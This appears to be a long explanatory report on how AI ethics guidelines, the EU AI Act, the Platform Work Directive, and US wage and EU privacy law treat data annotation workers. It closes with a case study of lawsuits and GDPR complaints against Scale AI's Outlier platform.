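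Concern about severe risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, can hardly explain why the early guidelines left out labellers, because few of the guidelines gave those risks priority. Corrêa and colleagues found that only about 2% of the documents they reviewed were concerned mainly with long-term risks. Another 52% combined short-term and long-term concerns, but that category is broad enough to include job losses and environmental damage. In his preprint, Hagendorff even wrote that none of his 21 documents discussed threats to human existence or the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He overstated this, since his documents included OpenAI's Charter, which is almost entirely about making artificial general intelligence safe.

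Governments began holding summits on AI safety in 2023, after most of these guidelines had appeared. Severe risks may well have taken up more of the agenda since then, but neither count covers enough of the later period to test this. *Securing US AI Supply Chains* (Sajjad, 2025), a policy paper about annotation in Africa and Asia, argues instead that the pursuit of AI dominance has diverted American policymakers' attention. This is plausible, but Sajjad offers it as an opinion about priorities.

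### What a mention is worth

Counting mentions of annotation is a poor way to measure protection for labellers. India would do well in such a count, because its government has discussed annotation in at least three major documents. Ghana and Rwanda would also get credit for promoting the work, while Egypt would get none. Yet according to Obia and the Aapti researchers, none of these governments' AI policies protects labellers.

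Mentioning annotation workers in a guideline could sometimes make their work worse. Posada, who has interviewed dozens of data workers in Latin America, observes that AI developers often describe these workers as a source of bias whose errors and opinions distort the data. Vendors respond by giving workers less discretion and watching them more closely. A guideline that urged developers to guard against biased annotators would count as a mention, but it could encourage these tighter controls.

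Omissions are also hard to interpret, because an AI guideline may leave out annotation workers on the view that labour law should protect them. That view is respectable, since a parliament can set a minimum wage and send inspectors to enforce it, which a company's list of principles cannot do. If this was the reason, the gap in Hagendorff's table reflects a division of responsibilities rather than neglect.

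But the guidelines do cover other subjects that existing laws address. Many countries have laws on privacy and discrimination, yet 18 of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's journal version cover each of these subjects. Several also discuss the future of employment, which labour ministries already handle.

Leaving annotation to labour law also works only if that law covers the workers. A law in the Indian state of Karnataka requires platforms to handle workers' complaints, help pay for their social security and share information about automated systems. Gupta and Nighat think such laws could help data workers a good deal. But a law about platforms does not cover the employees of outsourcing firms.

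## The European Union's AI Act and Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive in 2024. The AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI systems, and treats annotation as a step in preparing data. The Platform Work Directive is a labour law that also includes some data protection rules. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, including those who label data online, as long as they do the work inside the Union.

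The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires national governments to pass their own laws. They had until 2 December 2026 to do so, and most missed the deadline.

### Where the AI Act deals with annotation

The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applications. Under the main provision on data, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a company that trains a high-risk system must properly manage its data, including operations such as "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article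 17, on quality management, also requires written procedures for data labelling.

The developer then has to describe its work in technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the documentation covers where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected them, and its "labelling procedures". A company building a hiring tool might write that three people scored each CV from 1 to 5, that it used the middle score, and that a senior reviewer settled large disagreements. It would not have to say who the three people were, where they lived or what they earned per CV.

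The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are vaguer about annotation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must prepare technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the documentation's contents, which can vary with the model's size and risks. Annex XII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, requires developers to give companies that build products on their models information about "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Rating a chatbot's answers may well count as curation, but the clause doesn't mention it. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content.

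| Provision | What the developer must do | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Manage a high-risk system's data, including annotation and labelling | Regulators, through the documentation |
| Article 17 | Keep written procedures for handling data, including labelling | Regulators |
| Annex IV | Describe the data's origin and the labelling procedures | Regulators |
| Annex XI | Describe a general-purpose model's data and how the developer curated them | The AI Office and national regulators, on request |
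| Annex XII | Describe the data more briefly | Companies that build on the model |
| Article 53 | Publish a summary of the training content | Everyone |

None of these provisions sets requirements for annotation workers' pay, hours, contracts or health, and a developer could comply with all of them without knowing who its annotators were.

The documentation might still help someone find annotation workers. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, point out that national authorities responsible for fundamental rights can request documents that companies produce under the Act. In some countries these authorities include labour inspectorates. If the documentation for a hiring tool named the vendor that supplied the labels, an inspector could start with that vendor. But a developer might interpret "provenance" more loosely and write only that it had bought the labels from a third party.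 The inspector's powers would also normally end at the national border.

Article 10 could also affect working conditions indirectly. A developer that finds too many mistakes in its labels can either pay for slower, more careful work or have the vendor monitor workers more closely. Posada's account of how vendors behave suggests closer monitoring is more likely.

### Rules for people whom AI manages

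The AI Act's rules about workers protect people whose employers use AI to manage them. As Lazaro Cabrera and Maier explain, the Act bans most software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Systems that recruit, promote, dismiss, monitor or evaluate people, or allocate tasks to them, count as high-risk. Employers must tell workers before introducing such a system. People affected by a system's decisions have a right to an explanation and can complain to a regulator, though the regulator doesn't have to investigate. Developers can avoid most of these obligations if they conclude that their system poses no significant risk.

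An annotation worker could benefit from the AI Act if the platform used AI to rate her answers or choose her tasks. The Act's high-risk category includes self-employed people, so the platform could not escape it just by calling her a contractor. But it might avoid the duty to warn her in advance about the system, because that duty falls on employers. Helping to train AI would not in itself give her any rights under the Act.

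Companies must also support "AI literacy", meaning the skills to use AI and understand its effects, among their staff and other people who operate AI systems on their behalf. That group might include a contractor who corrects a voice assistant's transcriptions, but the duty would entitle her only to some training.

Most of the workplace rules do not apply yet. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, legislators postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. They also weakened the literacy duty, which had required companies to ensure that their staff had enough of these skills. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the main dates are now:

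- 2 February 2025 for the first prohibitions, including the one on reading workers' emotions;
- 2 August 2025 for the duties of general-purpose model developers, with enforcement from 2 August 2026;
- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

So Article 10 does not yet bind the developer of a hiring tool. The original date for employment systems was 2 August 2026, 16 months before the new one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

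Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a critique of the Commission's proposal for these amendments, argues that the AI Act follows the logic of consumer protection and that workers need labour law instead. By then the EU had adopted a labour law for people who work through platforms.

### Which companies count as platforms

In the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a digital labour platform is a company whose service meets four conditions:

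- it provides the service at least partly online;
- it does so at a customer's request;
- organising individuals' paid work is an essential part of the service, whether they work online or in a particular place;
- it uses automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them.

A crowdwork site that offers labelling tasks, times them and scores the answers meets all four conditions. The European Union names microwork and crowdwork platforms in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, and gives "tagging" as an example of what people do on them. A website that only advertises jobs is not a platform.

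The recitals also mention platforms that serve themselves or another company in the same group. An annotation company that runs its own crowdwork site, as Scale AI did with Remotasks, would therefore find it hard to argue that the site has no customers.

Many annotation workers sign up through an intermediary, as the Egyptian workers did when they joined Microsoft's UHRS through Clickworker. The directive requires governments to give such workers the same protection as people who deal with the platform directly. If a court classed UHRS as a platform, a worker in Madrid could have rights even though she had never signed anything with Microsoft. Governments can make the platform and the intermediary jointly liable, but the directive requires this only "where appropriate". Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, thinks evasion through subcontractors may be the most serious threat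 to the directive. He wants governments to place the duties on whichever company organises the work.

The directive places no duties on clients. An AI developer that orders labels from an independent platform owes the workers nothing under it, even if the developer wrote the instructions and set the deadline.

The directive might not cover employees of outsourcing firms, because a court might not see a firm that sells labels made by its office staff as a platform. These employees already have employment contracts, so they don't need help to prove their status, but they could benefit from the directive's rules on automated management. Minotakis, in *Regulating AI in the Workplace*, worries that the EU is dividing workers further by giving its stronger protections to platform workers. Two people in the same city could label the same pictures, one on a platform and one in an office, and only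 the platform worker might have a right to know how software scores her.

### How the presumption of employment works

Normally, a contractor who thinks she is an employee has to prove it. Under the directive, she has to show facts indicating that the platform directs and controls her work. The court then presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves that she is not, which lawyers call a *rebuttable* presumption.

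A woman who labels street photographs at home, for example, could show that the platform sets the price of each task, times her work, blocks her from better tasks if her accuracy drops below 90% and can suspend her account. The platform might reply that she chooses her own hours, turns down tasks whenever she likes and also works for two competitors. A court would weigh these facts under its own country's definition of employment.

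National definitions therefore matter a great deal. As Witzak notes, earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves governments to decide what is enough. Social Europe, writing about one of those drafts, warned that courts rely on subordination, which roughly means that one side gives orders and the other follows them. Even people whose work a platform clearly organises may struggle to meet that test. The recitals help a little because they include penalties, as well as instructions, among the ways a platform can exercise control. A falling approval rating that cuts off a worker's access to tasks looks like such a penalty.

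In crowdwork, unlike in most food delivery, the client may write the instructions, set the price and decide whether to accept the answers, which lets the platform argue that any control is the client's.

The directive makes evidence easier to get, because courts can order a platform to hand over relevant documents, including confidential ones. A trade-secret claim would therefore not automatically keep the scoring rules out of a trial. A platform may not dismiss a worker or close her account for using her rights, and a labour authority that suspects misclassification has to act without waiting for her to sue. But the presumption of employment doesn't extend to tax or social security cases unless a government chooses to include them, and it applies only to work from 2 December 2026 onwards.

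### Explanations, reviews and refused payments

Contractors can use most of the rules on algorithmic management without winning a case about their employment status, because the rules rest partly on data protection law. A platform has to tell workers what its systems monitor, which factors affect decisions about them, how much weight each factor has, and on what grounds it can refuse payment or close an account. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. When the platform refuses to pay on the basis of an automated decision, it must give written reasons by the day the refusal takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. If the decision was wrong, the platform has to correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

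Mechanical Turk had nothing like this. Under the directive, a platform in Amazon's position would find it harder to refuse to compensate workers after a mass rejection like the one by AI Insights, though it could reply that the client had rejected the work, perhaps with the client's own software. The directive gives workers a right to have the platform explain "any decision taken or supported by an automated decision-making system", and its definition of such a system doesn't say who must own it, so a worker could argue that the client's script counts. The platform would presumably argue that it can explain only its own decisions. National laws could settle this by making platforms answer for rejections by clients.

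Several other rules address problems that crowdworkers once had to solve for themselves. Platforms must provide a private channel through which workers can talk to one another and to their representatives, and may not monitor it. Workers can take their ratings and reviews to another platform, though the directive does not require the new platform to accept them. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union. If data protection law allows it, a platform can still compare a worker's selfie with an earlier photo of the same worker, as Uber did with its drivers.

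The health rules are narrower and protect only people whom the law treats as employees. Platforms must assess the physical and psychological risks of their monitoring and decision-making systems. A program that pushes people to work faster clearly poses such a risk, but a stream of violent images comes from the task rather than from these systems. An annotator would have to rely mainly on the EU's general health and safety law for protection against harmful material.

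Fines for breaking the central rules on automated systems can be as high as those under the EU's data protection law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. The fine came before the directive's deadline, so regulators could already punish at least some of these practices.

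### A count of workers, for the authorities

The Platform Work Directive could make annotation workers in Europe easier for governments to find. It requires platforms to declare work done by "platform workers" to the authorities of the country where they do it. The directive defines platform workers as people who have an employment relationship or whom the law deems to have one. A platform that treats everyone as a contractor could therefore declare nobody until an authority or a court disagreed.

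The other provision covers contractors. Platforms must tell the authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them in each country, how active those people are, what their status is and which intermediaries the platform uses. They must update most of this information every six months, or once a year if they are small and their government allows it. On request, they must also give the average weekly hours and average income of people who regularly work through them.

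If platforms comply, governments will get worker counts that the World Bank could only estimate. These counts will still include some workers more than once and omit the employees of outsourcing firms. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish the counts.

### What European microworkers earn

The best evidence on the people these rules might help comes from EnCOre, a project by researchers from DiPLab, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Weizenbaum Institute. Between March 2023 and April 2024 they studied data work in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports the results of 577 online questionnaires, 18 focus groups and seven exploratory interviews.

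Three quarters of the microworkers earned less than €50 a month, and the median was between €20 and €25. These monthly totals may reflect short hours as well as low pay. Fewer than 20% depended on platforms as their main source of income, and 34% had a permanent salaried job. About a quarter did microwork because they lacked other paid work. In interviews and focus groups, workers said platforms withheld payments arbitrarily.

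The respondents' median age was 27, and well over half had a university degree. Portugal accounted for 33% of them, Italy 20% and Spain 14%, all countries with above-average unemployment. Because the questionnaire was voluntary and online, these shares also depend on where the researchers found people willing to answer, so they cannot show how common microwork is in each country. About one respondent in five had been born in another country. Some migrants in the focus groups were well qualified but could not find suitable jobs where they now lived.

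At these earnings, the presumption of employment will probably do little for most microworkers unless someone else brings the case. If a court ruling doubled the median worker's income, she would gain €20 to €25 a month, which would hardly justify hiring a lawyer. A union can sue on behalf of many workers at once, if national law allows it. The right to written reasons and a review may be more useful to a worker who has been refused a few euros in pay, since she can ask for both without going to court.

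Unpaid time would also be a problem even if she won. The recitals cite EU case law under which stand-by time is working time if it significantly restricts what else a person can do. A labeller who looks for tasks on and off at home would have trouble showing such a restriction. Witzak wants regulation to account for the time microworkers spend searching and waiting, but he says minimum pay will need reforms beyond the directive.

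EnCOre's researchers concluded that policy concentrates on location-based platforms, such as delivery and taxi services, and therefore represents microworkers poorly. Microworkers are scattered and isolated, and their injuries are more often psychological than physical. Policymakers can also dismiss their complaints by assuming that they chose the work freely. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 reflects the focus on location-based platforms. According to EUobserver, it confirmed that food couriers were employees, after a Supreme Court decision the year before. The criticism applies more to the national laws and public debate around the directive than to its text, which expressly includes online work.

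### Two visits to the European Parliament

On 22 February 2024, EnCOre brought a panel of microworkers to a forum of platform workers' unions and campaigners at the European Parliament, where they described their grievances. According to *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, the participants declared their solidarity and added the microworkers' demands to their later campaign materials.

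Eunews (2024) reported that France had voted against a compromise on the directive that was already weaker than earlier versions, while Germany, Greece and Estonia had abstained. Together, the four governments could block the compromise. By the final vote in October, only Germany was still abstaining, and no government voted against.

In *AI Workers Go To Brussels*, Casilli (2024) calls the February event "a key turning point" in the directive's adoption. He helped to organise it, and he does not name a government that changed its vote or a clause that changed because of it. The obstacle was among national governments, while most people at the forum were campaigners who already wanted the law. The event may have added to the political pressure, but its timing alone doesn't show that it did. It is easier to believe the more modest account that the event got microworkers' demands into a campaign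 about couriers and drivers.

Casilli, Miceli and Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Parliament's Left group, arranged a second meeting for 21 November 2024. The announced delegation of workers and organisers came from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States. Casilli describes it as the first such delegation the Parliament had welcomed. The EU had already adopted both laws, so the workers could hope to influence only how governments applied them and later policy. The directive doesn't cover work done in Colombia, Syria or the United States, so for workers there, later policy mattered most.

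### Four countries out of 27

Only four governments implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Unions fear that some of the remaining governments will weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive.

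It is less clear how the four laws will treat online crowdwork. The directive's definition of a platform includes online work, so a country that covered only couriers and drivers would not have implemented it fully. But the press has reported on the laws mainly as protection for delivery riders and taxi drivers, and neither Stawiska nor Haász mentions people who label data. The laws' effect on crowdwork will also depend on how labour authorities enforce them. An inspector can stop a courier in the street and ask who pays him, but needs the platform's records to find a labeller working at home.

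The European Commission responded by urging governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. It can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines, but the process is slow. Thoughts of European's October blog post *Zero for 27* (2026) puts the Commission's average handling time for such cases since 2018 at about a year and a half before any reaches the court.

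In the meantime, workers in most of the EU cannot use the directive against a platform. Under settled case law, a person can invoke an overdue directive against the state but not against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, but they cannot rewrite a statute that plainly contradicts it. A worker can also sue her government for the damage caused by its delay, though the case may take years.

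### One product, a labeller in Lisbon and a labeller in Nairobi

Suppose a company in Berlin is building software that ranks job applicants. It hires an American crowdwork platform to label CVs, and the platform divides them among its contractors. Marta, in Lisbon, and Achieng, in Nairobi, both read CVs in English and score each applicant's experience from 1 to 5.

The AI Act treats their work almost identically. From December 2027 the Berlin company will have to describe how it obtained the scores and check them for bias. If Achieng tends to score applicants with career gaps lower, the company may have to find and correct the pattern, because it could disadvantage women. The company will not have to find out what Achieng earns. The Act will give rights to the applicants whom the software ranks, but not to the two women for helping to train it.

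If the platform used AI to rate Marta and Achieng and assign their tasks, Marta might have a right to an explanation of an important decision. Achieng could not rely on that right, because the AI Act applies to affected people only if they are in the Union.

The directive treats them completely differently. It covers Marta's work because she works in the Union, even though the platform is American. Once Portugal has implemented it, she will be able to demand written reasons for a refused payment, have a human decide whether to close her account, and use the directive's presumption of employment if she claims to be an employee. But in June 2026 Portugal's parliament rejected the labour reform that would have implemented the directive, as Thoughts of a European reports. For now she has to rely on data protection law and on an older Portuguese rule that presumes employment for some platform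 workers. A labeller in Tallinn or Bratislava can already rely on a national law based on the directive.

None of this helps Achieng, because she does the work in Kenya. The directive doesn't require the platform to give her reasons, and she will not appear in the figures it sends to European authorities. Neither the AI Act nor the Platform Work Directive gives her a claim against the company in Berlin. If she worked for an outsourcing firm instead, Kenyan employment law would protect her, but normally only against that firm. The new international treaty on platform work could help her if Kenya ratified it. The EU's due diligence directive concerns harm in large companies' supply chains abroad.

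The difference could also affect how the platform divides the CVs. If it had to pay Marta a minimum wage, it could send more of them to Achieng. EnCOre's researchers already suspect that demand for European microworkers has fallen because work has moved to Africa, South-East Asia and South America. Some tasks are hard to move, such as recording a Lisbon accent or judging whether a joke works in Portugal, but workers elsewhere can score an English CV.

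## Scale AI: annotation work under wage law and privacy law

A labeller whom AI law does not protect may still have rights under older laws that cover people who work for pay or whose data a company holds. Workers have tried to use both against Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells annotation to many of the largest AI developers. In the United States, they have sued it over unpaid wages, and the Department of Labor investigated it for about a year. In Europe, five workers have complained to data protection authorities about how its platform Outlier monitors them.

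### Remotasks, Outlier and Meta

Scale AI started in 2016 and gets much of its annotation through its own platforms. Remotasks offered small tasks, such as drawing boxes around cars, to people in countries including Kenya and the Philippines. Outlier, a newer platform, looks for better-educated workers, who write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes in subjects such as coding and physics. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Outlier classes these workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task.

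noyb, the Vienna privacy group that filed the European complaints, estimates in its announcement *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that more than 900,000 people work through Outlier. If that number includes everyone with an account, far fewer may be working in any given week. The announcement also names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale AI's customers.

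Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal that Rijo puts at $14.8 billion. That price values the whole company at about $30 billion, roughly twice its previous valuation. Meta now profits from Scale's Outlier platform as well as buying work from it, but owning shares doesn't make Meta the employer of anyone on the platform.

### The federal wage inquiry

The Fair Labor Standards Act sets the US federal minimum wage and rules on overtime and record-keeping. It protects only employees, so investigators usually must first determine whether a platform has misclassified its contractors.

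Scale AI confirmed in March 2025 that the Department of Labor was investigating its compliance with the Act. Reuters' *US Labor Department investigating Nvidia, Amazon-backed startup Scale AI* (2025) reports that the inquiry had begun nearly a year earlier, under President Biden, and looked at pay practices and working conditions. The company said it had spent that time explaining its business model and the new industry to the department. Insurance Journal's *Labor Department Investigating Nvidia, Amazon-Backed Startup Scale AI* (2025) reports that the company also described its workers' feedback as "overwhelmingly positive".

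The department closed the inquiry two months later, under President Trump. Reuters' *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI* (2025) attributes the news to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Scale AI said it was "pleased with the update".

The department may have found nothing to pursue, but its priorities were also changing. *US Department of Labor Rolls Back Biden-Era FLSA Practices*, a July 2025 briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the department stopped enforcing a 2024 rule on who counts as a contractor. Under that rule, investigators had weighed six factors, including how much control the company had over the work and whether the work was integral to its business. An annotation company would find it hard to deny that its annotators' work is integral.

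The department also ruled out seeking "liquidated damages" in cases it settles before going to court. These are an extra payment to the worker, normally equal to the unpaid wages. Someone owed $2,000 could once have received $4,000 from such a settlement, but can now expect at most $2,000. A company therefore has less to lose if the department finds that it underpaid people.

### Four lawsuits

On 9 May 2025, the day the inquiry ended, Chloe Agape sued Scale AI and the contracting firm HireArt in San Francisco. The inquiry had also covered HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Agape had started at Scale AI as a contractor in November 2023, then moved to an hourly job in March 2024 and a salaried one that June. She says she did similar work in all three positions, although each gave her different rights.

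Agape alleges that software on workers' laptops counted their hours but missed meetings, phone calls and other work away from the computer. Each task also had a time allowance, and she says nobody was paid for time beyond it. Suppose a task pays $20 an hour with an allowance of 30 minutes, and a careful worker needs 45. She receives $10 for the 45 minutes, or $13.33 an hour. Agape also says she got no meal or rest breaks, even as a full-time employee, and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. She asked the court to let her sue on behalf of other workers too.

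Two earlier suits, from December 2024 and January 2025, make similar claims about pay, and the workers who sued also say that Scale AI misclassified them. Both suits were still pre-trial in May 2025. California law is unusually favourable to misclassification claims because it presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome the presumption, a company generally has to prove that it doesn't control how she works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Scale AI sells annotation, so it would struggle to prove the second point unless one of the law's exemptions applied.

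A fourth suit, also from January 2025, concerns psychological harm. Contractors say they had to "immerse themselves in deeply unsettling, often traumatic scenarios" to train AI models and received no mental health support. Minimum wage law doesn't address this harm, since well-paid work can still injure people. American employees usually claim for work injuries through an insurance scheme, without proving that the employer was at fault. Contractors generally have no access to it and have to prove the company's negligence in court.

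Scale AI told Gazetteer SF that its teams "work hard to ensure contributors are paid fairly" and that it would keep defending itself against inaccurate claims. It also repeated that feedback from its workers was overwhelmingly positive.

### What American data workers reported

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in 2025, is much less positive. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 at length. The survey covers the industry in general, including people who work for Google's contractors rating its search results, so its figures can't establish what Scale AI paid.

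The median respondent earned $15 an hour and was paid for 29 hours a week. The researchers multiply these to get annual earnings of $22,620, which assumes paid work in all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available. For someone with the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would lower the hourly rate from $15 to $11.76. That is still well above the wages on Mechanical Turk, where unpaid time also lowers hourly pay.

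More than half of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated completion time thought it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked proper training.

A union that hopes to organise data workers stands to benefit from such findings, and people with grievances may be more willing to answer its questions. Oxford Economics' survey has the opposite problem, because it relied on Scale AI's own data and workers. Neither survey can show how common low pay is across the industry.

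In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers in Portugal, the United States, Britain, Argentina and Germany said that time spent on training and in meetings was mostly unpaid. When they counted all their unpaid work, a language worker in Portugal estimated her pay at around $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States estimated less than $5. These are individual recollections, but they describe the same kind of unpaid time as Agape does.

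### Whistleblowers and the state AI laws

Annotation workers often see a model's dangerous answers before the public does. In the union's survey, 74% of respondents worried about AI's contribution to disinformation and 54% about surveillance. American states have begun to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, partly to reveal such risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law sets standards for the pay, hours or contracts of the people who label data.

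SB 53 also forbids developers to punish whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An Outlier contractor might spend weeks trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, and end up knowing more about that danger than most of the developer's staff. She would still have trouble claiming protection, because the developer doesn't employ her and Scale AI calls her self-employed. As with wages, an older law may help workers whom the AI law wasn't designed to protect. Since 2022, New York's general whistleblower law has covered independent contractors who have no employees of their own.

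### Five complaints in Europe

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Two went to the Austrian authority and one each to the authorities of France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb filed each complaint on behalf of one Outlier worker and removed the worker's name before publishing the complaint.

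A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator, usually the one in the country where the office is. Scale AI has no such office, as Rijo explains, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work. The four authorities may therefore reach different conclusions about the same platform.

The complaints draw on research by the group DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses apps for workers and unions. In a report of 15 October, based partly on 35 interviews, they describe how Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers see at once. Whoever clicks first gets the task. Workers do not know when the next batch will come, and they are not paid while they wait. In Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), a former worker called Clara recalls having to rush so that other people would not take her work. Interviewees said tasks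 usually had a time limit of about 20 minutes, and that going over it halved their pay.

The interviewees earned about €1,200 a month on average, which the researchers estimated was 30% below the cost of living. The EnCOre study of European microworkers found a median of €20 to €25 a month. The two groups are hard to compare, but some people on Outlier evidently depend on it for a living. An employment claim could be worth far more to them than to a typical microworker.

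The researchers identified 16 monitoring tools, while the complaints cite up to 19 trackers. The Dutch complaint includes a record of the data that left one worker's computer on 22 May 2026. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the record shows connections to seven services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, whose software records how people use a website. According to the French complaint, Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, and the page contacted it every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

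Other trackers sent details to social networks. Advertisers put a small piece of code, called a pixel, on their websites to learn whether someone who saw an ad later signed up or bought something. noyb says these pixels kept running on Outlier while people worked. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Meta, which owns Facebook, is also a customer of Scale AI and its largest known shareholder.

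Workers had to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. The complaints describe these checks as invasive and say that Outlier repeated them without explanation. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data, such as facial measurements that identify a person. However, Scale AI does have a problem with fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including Outlier accounts. A check at sign-up can't catch someone who buys an account afterwards, so there is a reasonable case for some later checks. The regulators will have to decide whether Outlier's checks were necessary and properly explained.

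**Unanswered requests.** Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Four workers did so between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints none of them got an answer. The company has one month to reply, which it can extend to three in complicated cases, so even a reply to a request made on the last day of May would have been overdue by September. This is probably the easiest of the three complaints to decide, because Scale AI can disprove it by producing its replies.

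### Did the workers agree to it?

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October and said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, compares this reply with Outlier's own privacy policy and its notice about screen monitoring. They disclose a good deal:

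| Data | What Scale AI says it may collect | How long it may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documents, selfies and facial measurements | Up to two years after the worker last uses the service |
| Screenshots | About one a minute on monitored projects | Seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation |
| Screen video | Recordings in some circumstances | 90 days, with exceptions |

Popular AI notes that, under the policy, Scale AI may also share workers' details with advertising companies and social networks for marketing. Scale AI can therefore reasonably argue that it told workers about such practices. But telling people about data collection doesn't make it lawful, because a company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

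Consent is one of those grounds, and it has to be freely given. An Outlier worker can refuse screen monitoring, but she can't do paid work on projects that require it. Scale AI seems to recognise the difficulty, since it says in its screen-monitoring notice that it relies on its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR rather than on consent. To use this ground, a company has to show that it needs the data for a proper purpose and that the worker's rights don't outweigh that purpose.

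Protecting a client's secrets might justify screenshots on a confidential project, but it seems a much weaker reason for using a TikTok or Facebook pixel. European rules generally require consent for trackers that a website doesn't strictly need. The screen-monitoring notice covers only Scale AI's own tool, so its assurances, such as the promise not to record microphone sound, don't apply to what the outside trackers collect.

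According to the notice, automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single screenshot can be enough. A worker might lose money because a private message was on her screen when a screenshot was taken. Where countries have implemented it, the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions.

### What the authorities could order

noyb wants the regulators to investigate and to consider fines. Under the GDPR, these can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator can also order Scale AI to answer the access requests, delete data or stop using particular trackers. Such orders would help workers on Outlier more directly than a fine, which goes to the state. Either could be hard to enforce against a company with no main office in the EU.

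A data protection authority can't order Scale AI to pay for waiting time or declare that its contractors are employees, but it can uncover evidence for a wage claim. A full answer to an access request might include records of when a worker logged in, how long her tasks took and why the platform rejected her work.

The complaints also concern how the platform distributes tasks, which noyb has asked regulators to examine. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker who didn't sleep would have just over seven minutes per task. According to Bot Mutiny, he added that Italy's privacy authority had fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021 over similar game-like incentives. Privacy regulators have thus already dealt with issues that closely resemble working conditions, but they can do so only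 where personal data is involved.

### Access requests from Kenya and Nigeria

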